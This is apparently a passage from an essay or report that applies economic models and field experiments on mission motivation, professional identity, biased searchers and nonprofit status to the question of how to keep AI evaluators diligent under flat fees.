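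Motivation can also fall after people have joined. Besley and Ghatak treat the mission as a point on a line, such as the range from fully secular to strongly religious schooling. If the principal and agent can write the mission into the contract, a compromise halfway between their ideals can be best, because it makes the agent work harder and reduces the need for a bonus. If they can't, the principal may later move the mission towards its own ideal, and the agent will care less. A donor who makes a gift conditional on a change of mission can have the same effect. If an AI evaluator founded to study catastrophic risks drifted into routine product testing, its staff could put less effort into the catastrophic risks without any change in its reports, whereas in an ordinary business the loss would show up in the results.

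### Caring about the outcome or about the work

Besley and Ghatak's $\theta$ combines two motives, and an evaluator can have one without the other. An evaluator with outcome motivation cares whether harm is prevented, whoever prevents it, while one with duty motivation cares about having done the work properly, whatever its effect. Francois and Vlassopoulos (2008), in *Pro-social Motivation and the Delivery of Social Services*, call these output-oriented and action-oriented altruism.

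Francois (2000), in *'Public service motivation' as an argument for government provision*, modelled employees who make an effort because they care about its effect on a social service. He found conditions under which a government bureaucracy gets more of this effort than a profit-maximising firm. A firm may do worse partly because an owner who profits from good service will tend to make up for whatever an employee leaves undone, so the employee's own effort changes little. Francois (2003), in *Not-For-Profit Provision of Public Services*, points out that this kind of care only motivates people who believe they affect the final level of service. An evaluator could lose motivation in the same way if it expected the developer's own safety team to repeat every test.

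The usual source for the other motive is *Impure Altruism and Donations to Public Goods* (Andreoni, 1990), which proposes that people give to charity partly for a "warm glow", a satisfaction that comes from the act of giving and not from the total amount the charity raises. A sense of duty works the same way, because its reward also depends on what the person did. *Market Incentives and the Evolution of Intrinsic Motivation* (Besley and Ghatak, 2016) describes workers of this type, who enjoy effort and dislike slacking so much that they work whether or not anyone pays them for it.

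These motives respond differently to circumstances, as the earlier invented case shows. Diligent work cost the evaluator an extra \$40,000 and prevented \$500,000 of harm on average. Let $\alpha$ be the weight that an outcome-motivated evaluator gives to a dollar of harm to others, compared with a dollar of its own. It works diligently on a flat fee if $\alpha \times \$500{,}000$ is at least \$40,000, so a weight of 0.08 is enough. In general, if the evaluator thinks that the danger exists with probability $d$ and would cause harm $H$, and diligence raises the chance of finding it from $h_r$ to $h_d$, the weight has to be at least

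$$\alpha = \frac{c}{d\,(h_d-h_r)\,H}.$$

The threshold therefore depends on what the evaluator believes and on who else is looking.

| Situation | Average harm that diligence prevents | Weight needed |
|---|---|---|
| Sole evaluator, thinks danger is 10% likely | \$500,000 | 0.08 |
| Sole evaluator, thinks danger is 1% likely | \$50,000 | 0.8 |
| Danger 10% likely, another evaluator does routine work | \$350,000 | 0.11 |
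| Danger 10% likely, another evaluator is diligent | \$100,000 | 0.4 |
| Danger 1% likely, another evaluator is diligent | \$10,000 | 4 |

If the other evaluator is diligent, it catches 80 percent of dangers, so the first evaluator's extra effort only makes a difference in the remaining 20 percent. This assumes that the two search independently. If they use similar methods, the extra effort adds even less. Someone who put a weight of 4 on strangers' losses would pay four dollars to save them one, which hardly anybody does.

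Duty motivation is the same in all of these rows. An evaluator that would pay \$40,000 to avoid knowing it had done a sloppy job is diligent in every one.

Outcome motivation has a great advantage over a bounty when the danger is rare but severe. If the danger becomes a hundred times rarer and a hundred times worse, the bounty has to grow a hundredfold, but the required weight stays at 0.08 because $d$ and $H$ change by the same factor in opposite directions. This assumes that the evaluator's concern is proportional to both the size of the harm and its probability, even when that probability is one in a thousand.

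The threshold also depends on the developer's likely response. If the evaluator expects the developer to ignore half of all findings, the threshold doubles to 0.16. A developer with a record of ignoring warnings would therefore get less careful testing from evaluators who care about results, even if it paid them the same fee.

### Free-riding among evaluators

Adding a second evaluator can make detection worse. Suppose an evaluator with a weight of 0.1 works alone. It is diligent because its weight exceeds the threshold of 0.08, and it catches 80 percent of dangers. If a client hires a second evaluator with the same weight, each expects the other to find some dangers even with routine work. This raises the threshold to 0.11, so neither is diligent and together they catch 51 percent of dangers.

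If both have a weight of 0.2, only one of them will be diligent, and each would prefer to be the less diligent one. Together they catch 86 percent, only slightly more than a single diligent evaluator would. Two duty-motivated evaluators would both be diligent and catch 96 percent.

Charities face the same problem on a larger scale. Andreoni argued that if people cared only about the total supply of a public good, the fraction who contributed would shrink to zero as the economy grew. But the American Red Cross and National Public Radio have many donors, so he concluded that donors must also get something from giving itself.

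A client can avoid much of the free-riding by dividing up the work. If one evaluator alone examines biological weapons and another alone examines deception, each again has a threshold of 0.08 on its own question. But nobody then repeats anyone else's search, so the client loses a check on the quality of each. Dividing the work may still be worthwhile when evaluators are motivated by outcomes, but overlapping searches are better when they are motivated by duty.

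One weakness of duty is that it needs a standard. A night nurse knows what a proper round of the ward includes, but without settled methods, a conscientious AI evaluator may not know what duty requires. It could run every prompt on an agreed list, read the required number of transcripts and believe it had done its duty, without ever trying the approach that would have worked. An evaluator who cares about the outcome has a reason to keep looking after finishing the list.

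### Professional identity

Akerlof and Kranton (2005), in *Identity and the Economics of Organizations*, try to explain where a sense of duty comes from. They begin with the first day at West Point, the American military academy, where new cadets have their hair cut off, give up their own clothes and repeat a salute until they get it exactly right. The academy wants cadets to see themselves above all as army officers and to feel bad if they fall short of that standard. Akerlof and Kranton call this change in identity the ideal motivator where effort is hard to observe or hard to reward, as it is in battle.

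In their model, a worker with income $y$ who makes effort $e$ has utility

$$U = \ln y - e + I_c - t_c\,\lvert e^*(c) - e\rvert.$$

Here $c$ is the category the worker places herself in, $I_c$ is what she gets from belonging to it, $e^*(c)$ is the ideal effort for someone in it, and $t_c$ measures how much she minds falling short of that ideal. The ideal is high effort for an "insider", who identifies with the organisation, and as little effort as possible for an "outsider".

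A flat fee pays the same for diligent and routine work. An insider who does routine work saves some effort but loses $t_c$ times that amount in self-respect, so she is diligent if $t_c$ is at least 1. In the invented case, falling short would have to feel as bad as losing \$40,000. If $t_c$ is below 1, the employer in Akerlof and Kranton's model still needs to vary pay, though less than for someone without the identity. An employer with no signal to tie pay to can't do this, so a weak professional identity won't make her diligent. An outsider prefers routine work, because diligence takes more effort and also hurts her self-image.

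Akerlof and Kranton expect employers to invest in getting workers to identify with the organization when this is easy to do, when effort is hard to observe and when high effort is critical. AI evaluation clearly meets the last two conditions, but it is less obvious that it meets the first. The army can isolate its recruits, many of whom joined because they already admired it, and leaving is difficult. An evaluator's staff may well have chosen the work for its purpose too, but they can easily move to another job.

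It also matters which group people identify with. An insider in this model acts in the interest of her firm. If an evaluator's staff work inside a developer and come to identify with it, they may live up to an ideal that includes getting the product out on time. An identity as evaluators, with norms that are the same whichever developer they are testing, would make them diligent. Besley and Ghatak (2016) suggest that identity matters most in professions with specific ethics and obligations, and that part of professional training may be to instil them. Doctors and auditors have long training and written codes, and AI evaluators would need something comparable, including a shared idea of what $e^*$ is.

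Supervision may damage identity. Drawing on ethnographies and psychology experiments, Akerlof and Kranton (2008) assume in a later model that a supervisor who reports on workers creates a rift and turns them into outsiders. Without such a supervisor, the workers form a cohesive group with its own norms. This complicates the case for log reviews, even though a free and informative review can only help in pure contract theory. If evaluators see the reviewer as an informer, the client gains a noisy signal but loses some of the self-respect that motivated effort without it. A colleague who reads the same logs to improve the work might not have this effect.

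### What an audience can see

People also do good work in order to look good. Bénabou and Tirole (2006), in *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior*, write the benefit that a person gets from her image as

$$x\,\bigl(\gamma_a\,E[v_a \mid a,y] - \gamma_y\,E[v_y \mid a,y]\bigr).$$

Others see that she contributed $a$ to a good cause at a reward of $y$ per unit, and they estimate how much she cares about the cause ($v_a$) and about money ($v_y$). She wants the first estimate to be high and the second to be low, and the two $\gamma$ terms measure how strongly she wants each. The factor $x$ measures how visible her contribution is. If nobody can see it, $x$ and the whole expression are zero.

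A flat fee helps here, because a reward makes good deeds weaker evidence of good motives. In the simplest case, observers give a person's contribution the weight

$$\frac{1}{1 + y^2\,\sigma_y^2/\sigma_a^2}$$

when they judge how much she cares, where $\sigma_y$ and $\sigma_a$ measure how much people differ in greed and in care. If they differ equally in both, the weight is 1 with no reward, one half with a reward of 1 and one fifth with a reward of 2. An evaluator who earns the same whatever it does can at least show that it didn't work late for a bonus.

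But it has to show this to someone. Bénabou and Tirole cite Patricia Funk's study of the introduction of voting by mail in Switzerland, which made voting easier but also hid who had done their civic duty. Turnout didn't rise overall, and it fell in small communes, where neighbours would presumably have noticed who came to the polling station.

An evaluator's client sees little of its effort, but colleagues who share its logs see more, and so do outside scientists if it publishes its evidence. Publication therefore gives the evaluator an audience whose respect is worth having. But its reputation depends on what that audience notices, and an alarming demonstration attracts more attention than two hundred fruitless attempts. Image motivation therefore leads the evaluator to favour searches that are likely to produce a finding it can demonstrate.

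Bénabou and Tirole point out that people also want to look good to themselves. People forget why they did things more easily than what they did, so they judge their own character partly by their past actions. This would motivate an evaluator even when nobody was watching. But people can protect their self-image fairly easily by avoiding information. Bénabou and Tirole describe an experiment by Jason Dana and colleagues in which people could choose not to learn how their decisions affected others. Many who had seemed altruistic preferred not to know, and then chose selfishly. Similarly, an evaluator can leave a strange transcript unopened and avoid seeing herself as someone who ignored a warning.

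### Evaluators who believe in the danger

The strength of outcome motivation depends on how much an evaluator cares about others multiplied by how likely it thinks the danger is. In the invented case, an evaluator with a weight of 0.3 is diligent only if it thinks the danger is at least 2.7 percent likely. If two people care equally about others, the one who puts the chance at 10 percent will search hard on a flat fee, while the one who puts it at 1 percent will do routine work or, more likely, find another job. An organisation that relies on outcome motivation will therefore fill up with people who believe the danger is real.

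They may still be right, perhaps because they have studied the danger more closely than their critics have. But they thought the danger likely before the test, so a developer or a sceptical official can fairly ask whether that belief affected the result.

The selection is weaker for people who care about their own part in events. Prendergast's 2004 draft of *The Motivation and Bias of Bureaucrats* gives the example of a pacifist in wartime. If he cares only about how many people die, he should join the army, since he will shoot fewer people than whoever would take his place. Most pacifists refuse because they care about what they themselves do. Similarly, someone who thinks building frontier AI is wrong might evaluate models for a developer to reduce the harm, or might want nothing to do with the developer.

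Prendergast (2007), in the published version, argues that an employer may want biased staff. In his model, an official decides whether to grant something to a client, and can make an effort to find out whether the client deserves it. The official also puts weight on the client's welfare, positive if he is sympathetic and negative if he is hostile. Patients want surgery only if they need it, so they benefit from an accurate diagnosis, and a doctor who cares about them works harder to get one. Tax cheats benefit from sloppy audits, so a hostile auditor is better than a sympathetic one, who would have a reason not to look closely.

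Let $\beta_1$ be what a deserving client gains from a correct decision, and $\beta_0$ what an undeserving one gains. If the authorities later correct a share $\rho_1$ of the mistakes made against deserving clients and a share $\rho_0$ of those made in favour of undeserving ones, sympathy increases effort only if

$$\beta_1(1-\rho_1) + \beta_0(1-\rho_0) \ge 0.$$

Clients complain about mistakes that hurt them and keep quiet about the rest, so $\rho_1$ is usually higher than $\rho_0$.

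In AI evaluation, the developer corresponds to the client and the public to the employer. Suppose clearance to release a model is worth 1 to the developer whether or not the model is safe, so that $\beta_1 = 1$ and $\beta_0 = -1$. The developer disputes false alarms and gets 60 percent of them overturned, while only 10 percent of wrongful clearances ever come to light. Weighting each $\beta$ by the share of errors that go uncorrected gives a sum of 0.4 − 0.9, or −0.5. Accurate evaluation hurts this developer on average, so an evaluator who wishes it well has a reason to be lazy, and a suspicious one will work harder. If releasing a dangerous model would ruin the developer, $\beta_0$ becomes +1 and the sum becomes 1.3. Accurate evaluation then benefits the developer, and a friendly evaluator will serve it well. Much of the disagreement over how close evaluators should be to developers is about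 which of these cases is more common.

In this model, bias affects the official's effort but not the verdict. Prendergast's draft assumes that the employer can see whatever information the official has found, so the official can't slant it. AI evaluators often can slant what they find, so the value of a suspicious evaluator depends heavily on whether others can check its evidence.

Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 models are dangerous. A suspicious but diligent evaluator finds 80 of them but raises false alarms about 180 of the 900 safe ones. An impartial evaluator who does routine work finds 30 and raises no false alarms. Only 31 percent of the suspicious evaluator's alarms are right, so if nobody can check them, developers will soon stop listening. If others can replay each finding and throw out the false ones, the client learns of 80 dangerous models instead of 30. This requires checking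 260 claims, but checking a claimed attack usually takes far less work than searching for one.

The suspicious evaluator's clean reports are also more reliable. Of the models it clears, 2.7 percent are dangerous, compared with 7.2 percent for the impartial evaluator. A reader who knows that an evaluator was hoping to find a problem has some assurance that it looked. A bias toward clearing the model has no such advantage, because it leaves the reader nothing to check.

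This defence of biased searchers is strong when they are looking for ways around a model's safeguards, because each method either works or doesn't. It is much weaker for a question such as whether a model would work against the people in charge of it. The evidence may be a few ambiguous transcripts, and a suspicious evaluator can choose which to quote and leave out the control experiment that would have given an innocent explanation. Checkers who share the evaluator's fears may make the same choices. For judgments like these, a client would prefer someone who searches hard out of duty and has no stake in the answer.

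In Prendergast's model, unless pay is high enough to attract everyone, the job draws people from both extremes. Some want what the employer wants and will work hard at it. Others want the opposite and take the job partly to keep out someone who would work harder. In AI evaluation, these two groups would be people who greatly fear the technology and people who are eager to see it released. People with milder views would find better-paid work elsewhere.

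## Experiments on mission, pay and effort

If motivation can replace incentive pay, people on a flat wage should work harder when they care about the cause. Comparing a charity's staff with a bank's can't show this, because people choose their employers and the two groups may differ in many other ways. Some experimenters therefore assign the cause or the pay at random and measure how much work people do. Others vary the job advertisement to see who applies.

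### Working for a cause on a flat wage

For *Motivating Agents*, Carpenter and Gong (2013) surveyed students about their politics before the 2012 US presidential election. About two weeks later, 207 of the students spent 15 minutes addressing and stuffing campaign letters to independent voters in Ohio. Carpenter and Gong randomly assigned each student to work for Barack Obama or Mitt Romney. Everyone received \$20, and some students also earned 50 cents or a dollar per letter.

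| Average number of letters finished | Flat pay | Flat pay plus a rate per letter |
|---|---|---|
| Working for the preferred party's candidate | 14.7 | 16.6 |
| Working for the other candidate | 6.3 | 11.8 |

On flat pay, supporters finished more than twice as many letters as opponents. Much of the gap came from students who finished none. Across both kinds of pay, this group included 35 of the 103 opponents and one of the 104 supporters.

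Organisations that evaluate AI seldom hire people who want them to fail, so it is more useful to compare supporters with people who hardly care. In the first survey, Carpenter and Gong had let each student divide \$100 between herself and a campaign, with a small chance that the choice would be carried out, and they treated students who gave nothing as indifferent. On flat pay, indifferent students finished about 10 letters. Committed supporters finished roughly 5 more, and committed opponents roughly 6 fewer. Indifference wasn't randomly assigned, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the first one. But it suggests that caring about the cause can raise effort by nearly half when pay is flat, and that a hostile recruit can reduce output by as much as a devoted one increases it.

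Another experiment, reported in *Paying for what kind of performance?* (Jones, Tonin and Vlassopoulos, 2018), found much less. It had 122 students form words from sets of letters for eight minutes, as in Scrabble. The number of words measured quantity and the points per word measured quality. For half of the students, each point also earned two cents for a local charity of their choice if the word was worth at least five points. Among students on a flat \$7, those working for a charity formed 31 words at 6.9 points each, and those without one formed 34 words at 6.7 points each. Neither difference is statistically significant, but with about thirty students in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest effect. The students also had little reason to slack, since they had nothing else to do for eight minutes and knew that the researchers wanted to see how many points they could get.

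In *Incentives for Motivated Agents*, Gerhards (2013) tested people who had already chosen a mission. She invited all 160 full-time employees at the German branch of an international humanitarian organisation, and 42 took part online. Each chose an effort level $e$ from 1 to 15. This effort cost them $e^2/2$ points, paid them $p$ points per unit and sent $20e$ points to a project. Someone who cared only about money would choose $e = p$. At the lowest rate, $p = 1$, the employees chose 6.6 on average when the money went to their favourite aid project and 5.0 when it went to a local theatre.

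Both numbers are far above the selfish choice of 1. Most of the extra effort appeared even for the theatre, so the employees were generous in general, and their own mission added 1.6. When Gerhards repeated the experiment with 72 students, the gap between the aid project and the theatre was again 1.6, so the preferred mission raised effort just as much among people who hadn't made a career of humanitarian work.

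It is less clear that people need to work for their favourite cause. *Motivating Agents* compared rival candidates, so anyone assigned to the candidate she opposed was working against her own side. In the experiments in *Job Mission as a Substitute for Monetary Incentives*, people worked as hard for a randomly chosen mission as for one that matched their preferences, although a prosocial mission did let employers pay less. *What drives motivated agents* reports that workers mostly care whether the employer shares their mission. An evaluator who would rather study loss of control may therefore work almost as hard at testing chatbots for everyday harms, as long as she thinks the work is worthwhile and believes her employer does too.

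### Health workers whose visits nobody checks

The experiment closest to the theory of hidden effort took place in Haripur, a district of Pakistan where the government employs 710 women as community health workers. Each has to visit every household in her area, 156 on average, once a month to check on pregnant women and children and give advice. She earns a fixed salary of about 17,500 rupees a month. Her managers don't monitor the visits, and by local accounts nobody ever loses the job.

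Khan (2023), in *Mission Motivation and Public Sector Performance*, measured the visits by asking ten randomly chosen households in each worker's area every month. Workers on flat pay, with no monitoring, training or bonus, reached 35 percent of households, about a third of what the job required. The workers had been in the job for 15 years on average, and its purpose was obvious.

Khan randomly assigned some workers to three monthly sessions about the mission. The workers wrote down what they thought the mission was, watched a video in which the district health officer said that no mother or child should go without basic health services, and discussed how this related to their work. They then took a refresher course in basic skills. A placebo group took only the refresher course. Another group could earn 25 rupees for each household they visited beyond their usual number, up to 500 rupees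 a month, which is less than 3 percent of their salary. A further group received both the mission sessions and the bonus.

| | Households visited | Pregnant women checked, if visited | Households screened for tuberculosis, if visited | Households visited in the month after the programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training or bonus | 35.3% | 35.9% | 36.0% | 29.8% |
| Mission sessions | +5.7 points | +6.0 | +5.0 | +5.1 |
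| Bonus | +9.7 | +0.7 | 0.0 | +2.9 |
| Both | +7.1 | +5.6 | +4.5 | +2.1 |
| Refresher course only | +1.3 | −3.5 | +1.1 | +1.5 |

The mission sessions raised the number of visits by about 16 percent. The effect is real, since the refresher course alone did almost nothing, but nearly 60 percent of households still went without a visit. A bonus worth a few dollars increased visits more, but it required someone to count them, which the health department didn't normally do.

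Workers who attended the mission sessions also did more during each visit, while those who had only the bonus did not. The bonus workers don't appear to have rushed, because their visits were as long as anyone else's. In the appendix to the version published in 2025, Khan also counts the households that received no visit. An index of the other tasks then rises by 0.19 standard deviations with the bonus and by 0.13 with the mission sessions, because more visits gave workers more opportunities for checks. The bonus therefore did not harm the unpaid tasks, which the mission sessions improved.

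In the month after the programme ended, only the workers who had received the mission sessions without a bonus still made significantly more visits than the control group. A year later, Khan asked the workers whether they would compile, without pay, a list of households with pregnant women or young children. In the control group 61 percent agreed, and the mission sessions raised that share by about 10 percentage points, though the estimate is imprecise.

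Khan also tested some explanations for why the sessions worked. They worked as well one-on-one as in groups, so the wish to look good to colleagues probably wasn't the main cause. Workers who attended didn't think managers were watching them more closely, but they agreed more strongly that the programme's mission matched their own thinking. An organisation can apparently strengthen the motivation of people it already employs, whereas the model of mission matching relied on choosing the right people.

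### Whether performance pay crowds out motivation

Crowding out means that payment or monitoring weakens a person's own reasons for doing good work. If this effect were strong, adding a bounty or bonus to an evaluator's flat fee could make the evaluator less diligent.

These experiments provide little evidence of an effect that strong. In Carpenter and Gong's experiment, payment per letter raised supporters' output by 13 percent and opponents' by 86 percent, making up for much of the opponents' lack of motivation. In Haripur, workers who received both treatments made at least as many visits as those who received only the mission sessions.

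They did make fewer visits than workers with only the bonus. Khan's explanation is that they spent more of their time on mothers and children and walked farther to reach outlying homes, giving up some bonus money to do the rest of the job properly.

The results after the payments stopped are less reassuring. The mission sessions had a lasting effect of 5.1 points on their own but only 2.1 points in the group that had also earned a bonus. When Khan adjusts for pre-existing differences between workers, the effects are 6.3 and −0.2 points. We would expect this pattern if workers had come to see the extra visits as something to do for money. But the group with both treatments had only 89 workers, so the difference may be due to chance.

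Gerhards does report crowding out. The difference in effort between the favourite aid project and the theatre was 1.6 at the lowest piece rate, 1.2 at the middle one and 0.4 at the highest, although total effort rose with pay in both cases. The data also fit another explanation. Carpenter and Gong assume that the satisfaction from helping a cause diminishes as one does more for it. Someone who already works hard for money would then have less reason to add effort, even if she cared as much as before.

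Performance pay harmed the unpaid part of the work when workers had no mission. In the word game, Jones and colleagues paid some students 10 cents per word, whatever its quality. When no charity benefited, these students formed 59 words, compared with 34 for students on flat pay, but average quality fell from 6.7 to 5.7 points. When a charity benefited from quality, the same payment raised the number of words only from 31 to 39 and lowered average quality from 6.9 to 6.5. By analogy, a client that pays for each test risks getting many shallow ones, though the risk is smaller if the evaluator cares what the tests are for.

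All of this evidence concerns pay that varies with output, so it gives no reason to think that a flat fee of any size reduces motivation. None of the experiments included a supervisor, so they don't show whether log reviews would turn evaluators into the "outsiders" that Akerlof and Kranton describe.

### Who applies when a job offers more

A larger fee can still affect diligence by attracting people who are more capable but care less about the mission, as some of the models predict.

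Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues (2020), in *Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent?*, tested this when Zambia created a new government post for rural health workers. They randomly divided 48 districts into two equal groups. In one, they used recruitment posters to advertise the job as a chance to "boost your career" and to list the better-paid posts a health worker could rise to. In the other, they used posters to ask people whether they wanted to serve their community. All recruits then trained together for a year and received the same information about careers, so later differences between the groups should reflect who had applied rather than what the job offered them.

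The researchers interviewed 1,585 applicants. Those from the career districts had somewhat better exam results (an average of 24.8 points, against 23.3), and 25 percent of them hoped for a higher-ranking medical post, compared with 19 percent in the other districts. They scored a little lower on prosociality, which combined a wish to stay in the community with a feeling that its interests were their own. That difference could easily be due to chance, and it came from the less skilled applicants, since the most skilled in both groups were about equally prosocial.

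Local panels chose mainly from the most skilled applicants, so the recruits from the career districts were more able and no less prosocial. They made 29 percent more household visits and organised twice as many community meetings. In the areas they served, the share of young children who were underweight was 25 percent lower.

Ashraf and colleagues explain why able applicants tend to care about the work. A talented person can usually earn more elsewhere, so she will apply for a modestly paid public job only if she values the work for its own sake. To illustrate the effect on recruitment, suppose an area has 100 ordinary people who could earn 60 elsewhere and 12 able people who could earn 100. In both groups, satisfaction from the job, measured in the same units as pay, is spread evenly from 0 to 60. Each person applies if the job's pay plus her satisfaction is at least what she could earn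 elsewhere. The employer has six posts and can see ability but not satisfaction.

| | Pay of 50 | Pay of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Able applicants | 2 | 8 |
| Ordinary applicants | 83 | 100 |
| Average satisfaction of all applicants | 35 | 31 |
| Able people among the six hired, if the employer takes the ablest | 2 | 6 |
| Average satisfaction of those six | 42 | 40 |

Higher pay attracts applicants who are less motivated on average, so an employer that hired at random would get less motivated staff. But if the employer picks the ablest applicants, higher pay triples the number of able recruits and leaves staff almost as motivated. This depends on the employer being able to recognise ability, which exam results made fairly easy in Zambia.

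Two other experiments seem to contradict each other. As Ashraf and colleagues summarise them, Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi (2013) found that higher salaries for civil service jobs in Mexico attracted better-qualified candidates who were just as prosocial, while Deserranno (2019) found that expecting higher earnings discouraged prosocial people from applying for a job with a nongovernmental organisation in Uganda.

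The results probably differ because applicants treat pay as a clue about what a job involves. The Ugandan job combined health promotion with commercial activities, so high expected earnings may have made it look more like sales work. The career poster in Zambia seems to have changed the job's image less. When the recruits arrived for training, both groups named service to the community as the main benefit and expected similar pay. If this explanation is right, a large fee is less likely to put off motivated people when they already know what the employer does and why.

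Some of the extra visits and meetings in the Zambian experiment could reflect ambition. District medical officers could nominate health workers for further training on merit, so recruits who wanted promotion had a reason to impress them. All the recruits had the same prospects, but those from the career districts may have cared more about them. The result therefore doesn't show how ambitious people behave when nobody can see their work. This matters for AI evaluators because an ambitious one can impress people with either a thorough search or a polished report.

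The researchers in Zambia asked applicants about their prosociality on the day of the job interview, when they had good reason to appear prosocial. Willingness to accept lower pay is a better test of motivation. After the first round of the word game, Jones and colleagues let students keep their original terms or switch to a flat \$9 without a charity. Of those who had earned a flat \$7 and worked for a charity, 61 percent kept the lower pay, and the more motivated students were more likely to do so. Of those who had earned 10 cents a word and worked for a charity, only 39 percent kept their original terms.

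Gerhards describes a similar result from Fehrler and Kosfeld. When they assigned students to work for a charity, effort didn't rise significantly. But students who chose a contract with a charity, even though it paid less, worked harder than the others. So a financial sacrifice helps to identify motivated people. However, better prospects attracted able recruits in Zambia, and an employer that demands a sacrifice may lose such people. AI evaluators can often earn far more elsewhere, so their sacrifice may already be large.

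### Effort without feedback

The main weakness of applying this evidence to AI evaluators is that someone could always measure effort or its results. The researchers counted letters and words, and asked households about visits. Participants could also usually see what they were achieving. In Gerhards's experiment, a table showed how much each unit of effort would raise for the project, and a health worker in Haripur met the mothers she advised. An evaluator searching for a rare danger may go years without any sign that her work has helped anyone.

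Some findings suggest which motives are likely to persist under these conditions. Gerhards reports that Tonin and Vlassopoulos (2010) tried to separate caring about a charity's total income from the warm glow of contributing to it. Caring about the total had no effect on effort, and the warm glow raised it only among women. Carpenter and Gong report that in Tonin and Vlassopoulos's later online experiment, a donation raised output by 20 percent whether or not its size depended on the worker's effort. When the donation was fixed, working harder brought the charity no more money, so outcome motivation can't explain the extra effort. Gratitude towards the employer or a feeling that one ought to work properly for a good cause might explain it. *Love the Job... or the Patient?* (Banuri, Keefer and de Walque, 2018) found that in health care, motivation based on the task itself produced significantly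 more effort than motivation based on the mission.

These findings support models in which people care about doing the work, whether or not they learn the outcome. But someone who enters data for a charity can at least count the entries she has finished. An AI evaluator who spends a week trying to provoke a dangerous behaviour and finds nothing can't tell whether she searched well or there was nothing to find.

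Researchers could test this directly by paying people a flat fee to read a series of long transcripts and telling them, truthfully, that very few contain a serious fault. Software would record how much each person read and which leads they followed, but nobody would learn whether they had missed anything. Some participants would believe that the fault could harm someone, others would belong to a profession with a standard for such searches, and a third group would have neither motive. Researchers would mainly compare participants' effort on the first transcript with their effort on the hundredth, after they had found nothing in the previous ninety-nine.

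## Nonprofit and for-profit nursing homes, hospitals and accreditors

A client can't see how much an evaluator cares about its work, but it can look up whether the evaluator is a nonprofit. A nonprofit may charge fees, earn a surplus and pay good salaries, but the law bars it from distributing profit to the people who control it. According to one theory, this makes nonprofits more trustworthy where buyers can't judge quality. Much of the evidence comes from nursing homes and hospitals, where nonprofits and for-profits do similar work.

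### Contract failure

The legal scholar Henry Hansmann argued in 1980 that buyers may prefer nonprofits when quality is hard to judge, because the people who run a nonprofit can't pocket the savings from cutting it and so have less reason to cheat. Parents who pay a nursery in advance, for example, can't easily tell whether it then hires cheaper and less competent staff. A contract doesn't protect them, and an owner who cuts quality can keep the savings. Hansmann called this problem contract failure.

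Glaeser and Shleifer (2001), in *Not-for-profit entrepreneurs*, cite evidence that for-profit nursing homes gave residents more sedatives, a cheap way to keep them calm. They also mention the Gemological Institute of America, a nonprofit whose work certifying the quality of diamonds resembles an AI evaluator's. They presume that it is a nonprofit partly to assure buyers that it has little to gain from being corrupted by sellers.

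### A model of the nonprofit promise

Glaeser and Shleifer turned Hansmann's idea into a model. A founder first decides whether her firm will be a nonprofit. She then sells one unit of a service and collects the price $P$. Only afterwards does she choose the quality $q$, which no court can verify. Buyers foresee her choice and pay

$$P = z - m(q^* - \hat q),$$

where $z$ is the price of full quality $q^*$, $\hat q$ is the quality they expect, and $m$ measures how much they care about any shortfall.

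The service costs $c(q)$ to produce, and each improvement costs more than the last. A for-profit founder keeps the profit, $P - c(q)$. A nonprofit founder has to spend it inside the organisation, for example on better offices or longer holidays. A dollar spent this way is worth only $\delta$ to her, which is less than a dollar in cash. Either founder also loses $b$ for each unit by which quality falls short, through a bad conscience or a damaged reputation. They therefore maximise

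$$P - c(q) - b(q^*-q) \qquad \text{(for-profit)}$$

$$\delta\,[P - c(q)] - b(q^*-q) \qquad \text{(nonprofit)}$$

Each founder already has the buyer's money when she chooses quality, so she only weighs the savings from a lower $q$ against the loss $b$. The best choices satisfy

$$c'(q_f) = b, \qquad c'(q_n) = \frac{b}{\delta}.$$

Because $b/\delta$ is larger than $b$, the nonprofit provides higher quality. Suppose a shortcut saves \$1,000. The for-profit founder can keep the money, but the nonprofit founder can only spend it on office comforts worth \$500 to her. If taking the shortcut would trouble either founder as much as losing \$700, the for-profit founder takes it and the nonprofit founder doesn't. Both take it if it would trouble them only as much as losing \$300.

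The result depends on $b$, the founder's concern for quality. If $c(q) = q^2/2$ and $\delta$ is one half, a for-profit founder chooses quality $b$ and a nonprofit founder chooses $2b$. A founder with a $b$ of zero provides no quality in either form, so nonprofit status raises quality only if the founder already cares about it.

Even a selfish founder may choose nonprofit status, because buyers expect better quality from a nonprofit and so pay more in advance. The table continues the example with $b = 0.3$ and $z = q^* = 1$.

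| | Price, nonprofit | Price, for-profit | Founder's payoff, nonprofit | Founder's payoff, for-profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers care a lot ($m = 1$) | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.045 |
| Buyers care less ($m = 0.5$) | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.19 | 0.395 |

A founder chooses nonprofit status only if buyers care enough about the quality they can't verify. Founders with a higher $b$ usually gain more from that choice, so nonprofit status can also signal that a founder cares. But the promise is credible only if she can't convert the firm later and take the money out.

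Vlassopoulos (2009), in *Quality, Reputation and the Choice of Organizational Form*, extended the model to repeated dealings and found that for-profit status is preferable when firms can sustain a reputation. This makes sense because an owner has more to lose from a scandal than a nonprofit manager, who could not have kept the future profits anyway. But firms can sustain such a reputation only if customers eventually learn what they bought, and an AI evaluator's clients seldom do when the evaluator reports no problems. *Rethinking the contract‐failure theory* (2026) rejects the theory more broadly, concluding that nonprofits are not generally more trustworthy and that comparing what the two kinds of manager would personally gain from cheating is the wrong method.

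### Nursing homes

Many nursing home residents can't judge their own care or complain about it, but some have relatives who can. If Hansmann was right, nonprofit homes should do better mainly for residents with nobody to monitor their care. *Asymmetric information, ownership and quality of care* (Chou, 2002) compared for-profit and nonprofit homes for residents with and without relatives able to monitor care. The two types of home differed where the home knew more about the care than residents and their relatives did.

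This is the closest test of the theory, because if nonprofit homes simply had more money or healthier residents, they should do better for both groups. The test isn't conclusive, since residents without relatives may differ in other ways too. *Ownership and quality in markets with asymmetric information* (2012) found a similar pattern in Minnesota, where for-profit homes provided lower quality on several measures, especially those that residents and families find harder to observe.

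For-profit owners also differ in how hard they pursue profit. Private equity firms buy companies largely with borrowed money and usually sell them within three to seven years. The firms' managers earn most of their pay from a share of the gain, typically 20 percent. Gupta, Howell and colleagues (2024) found in *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* that private equity ownership of American nursing homes raised patients' mortality by 11 percent.

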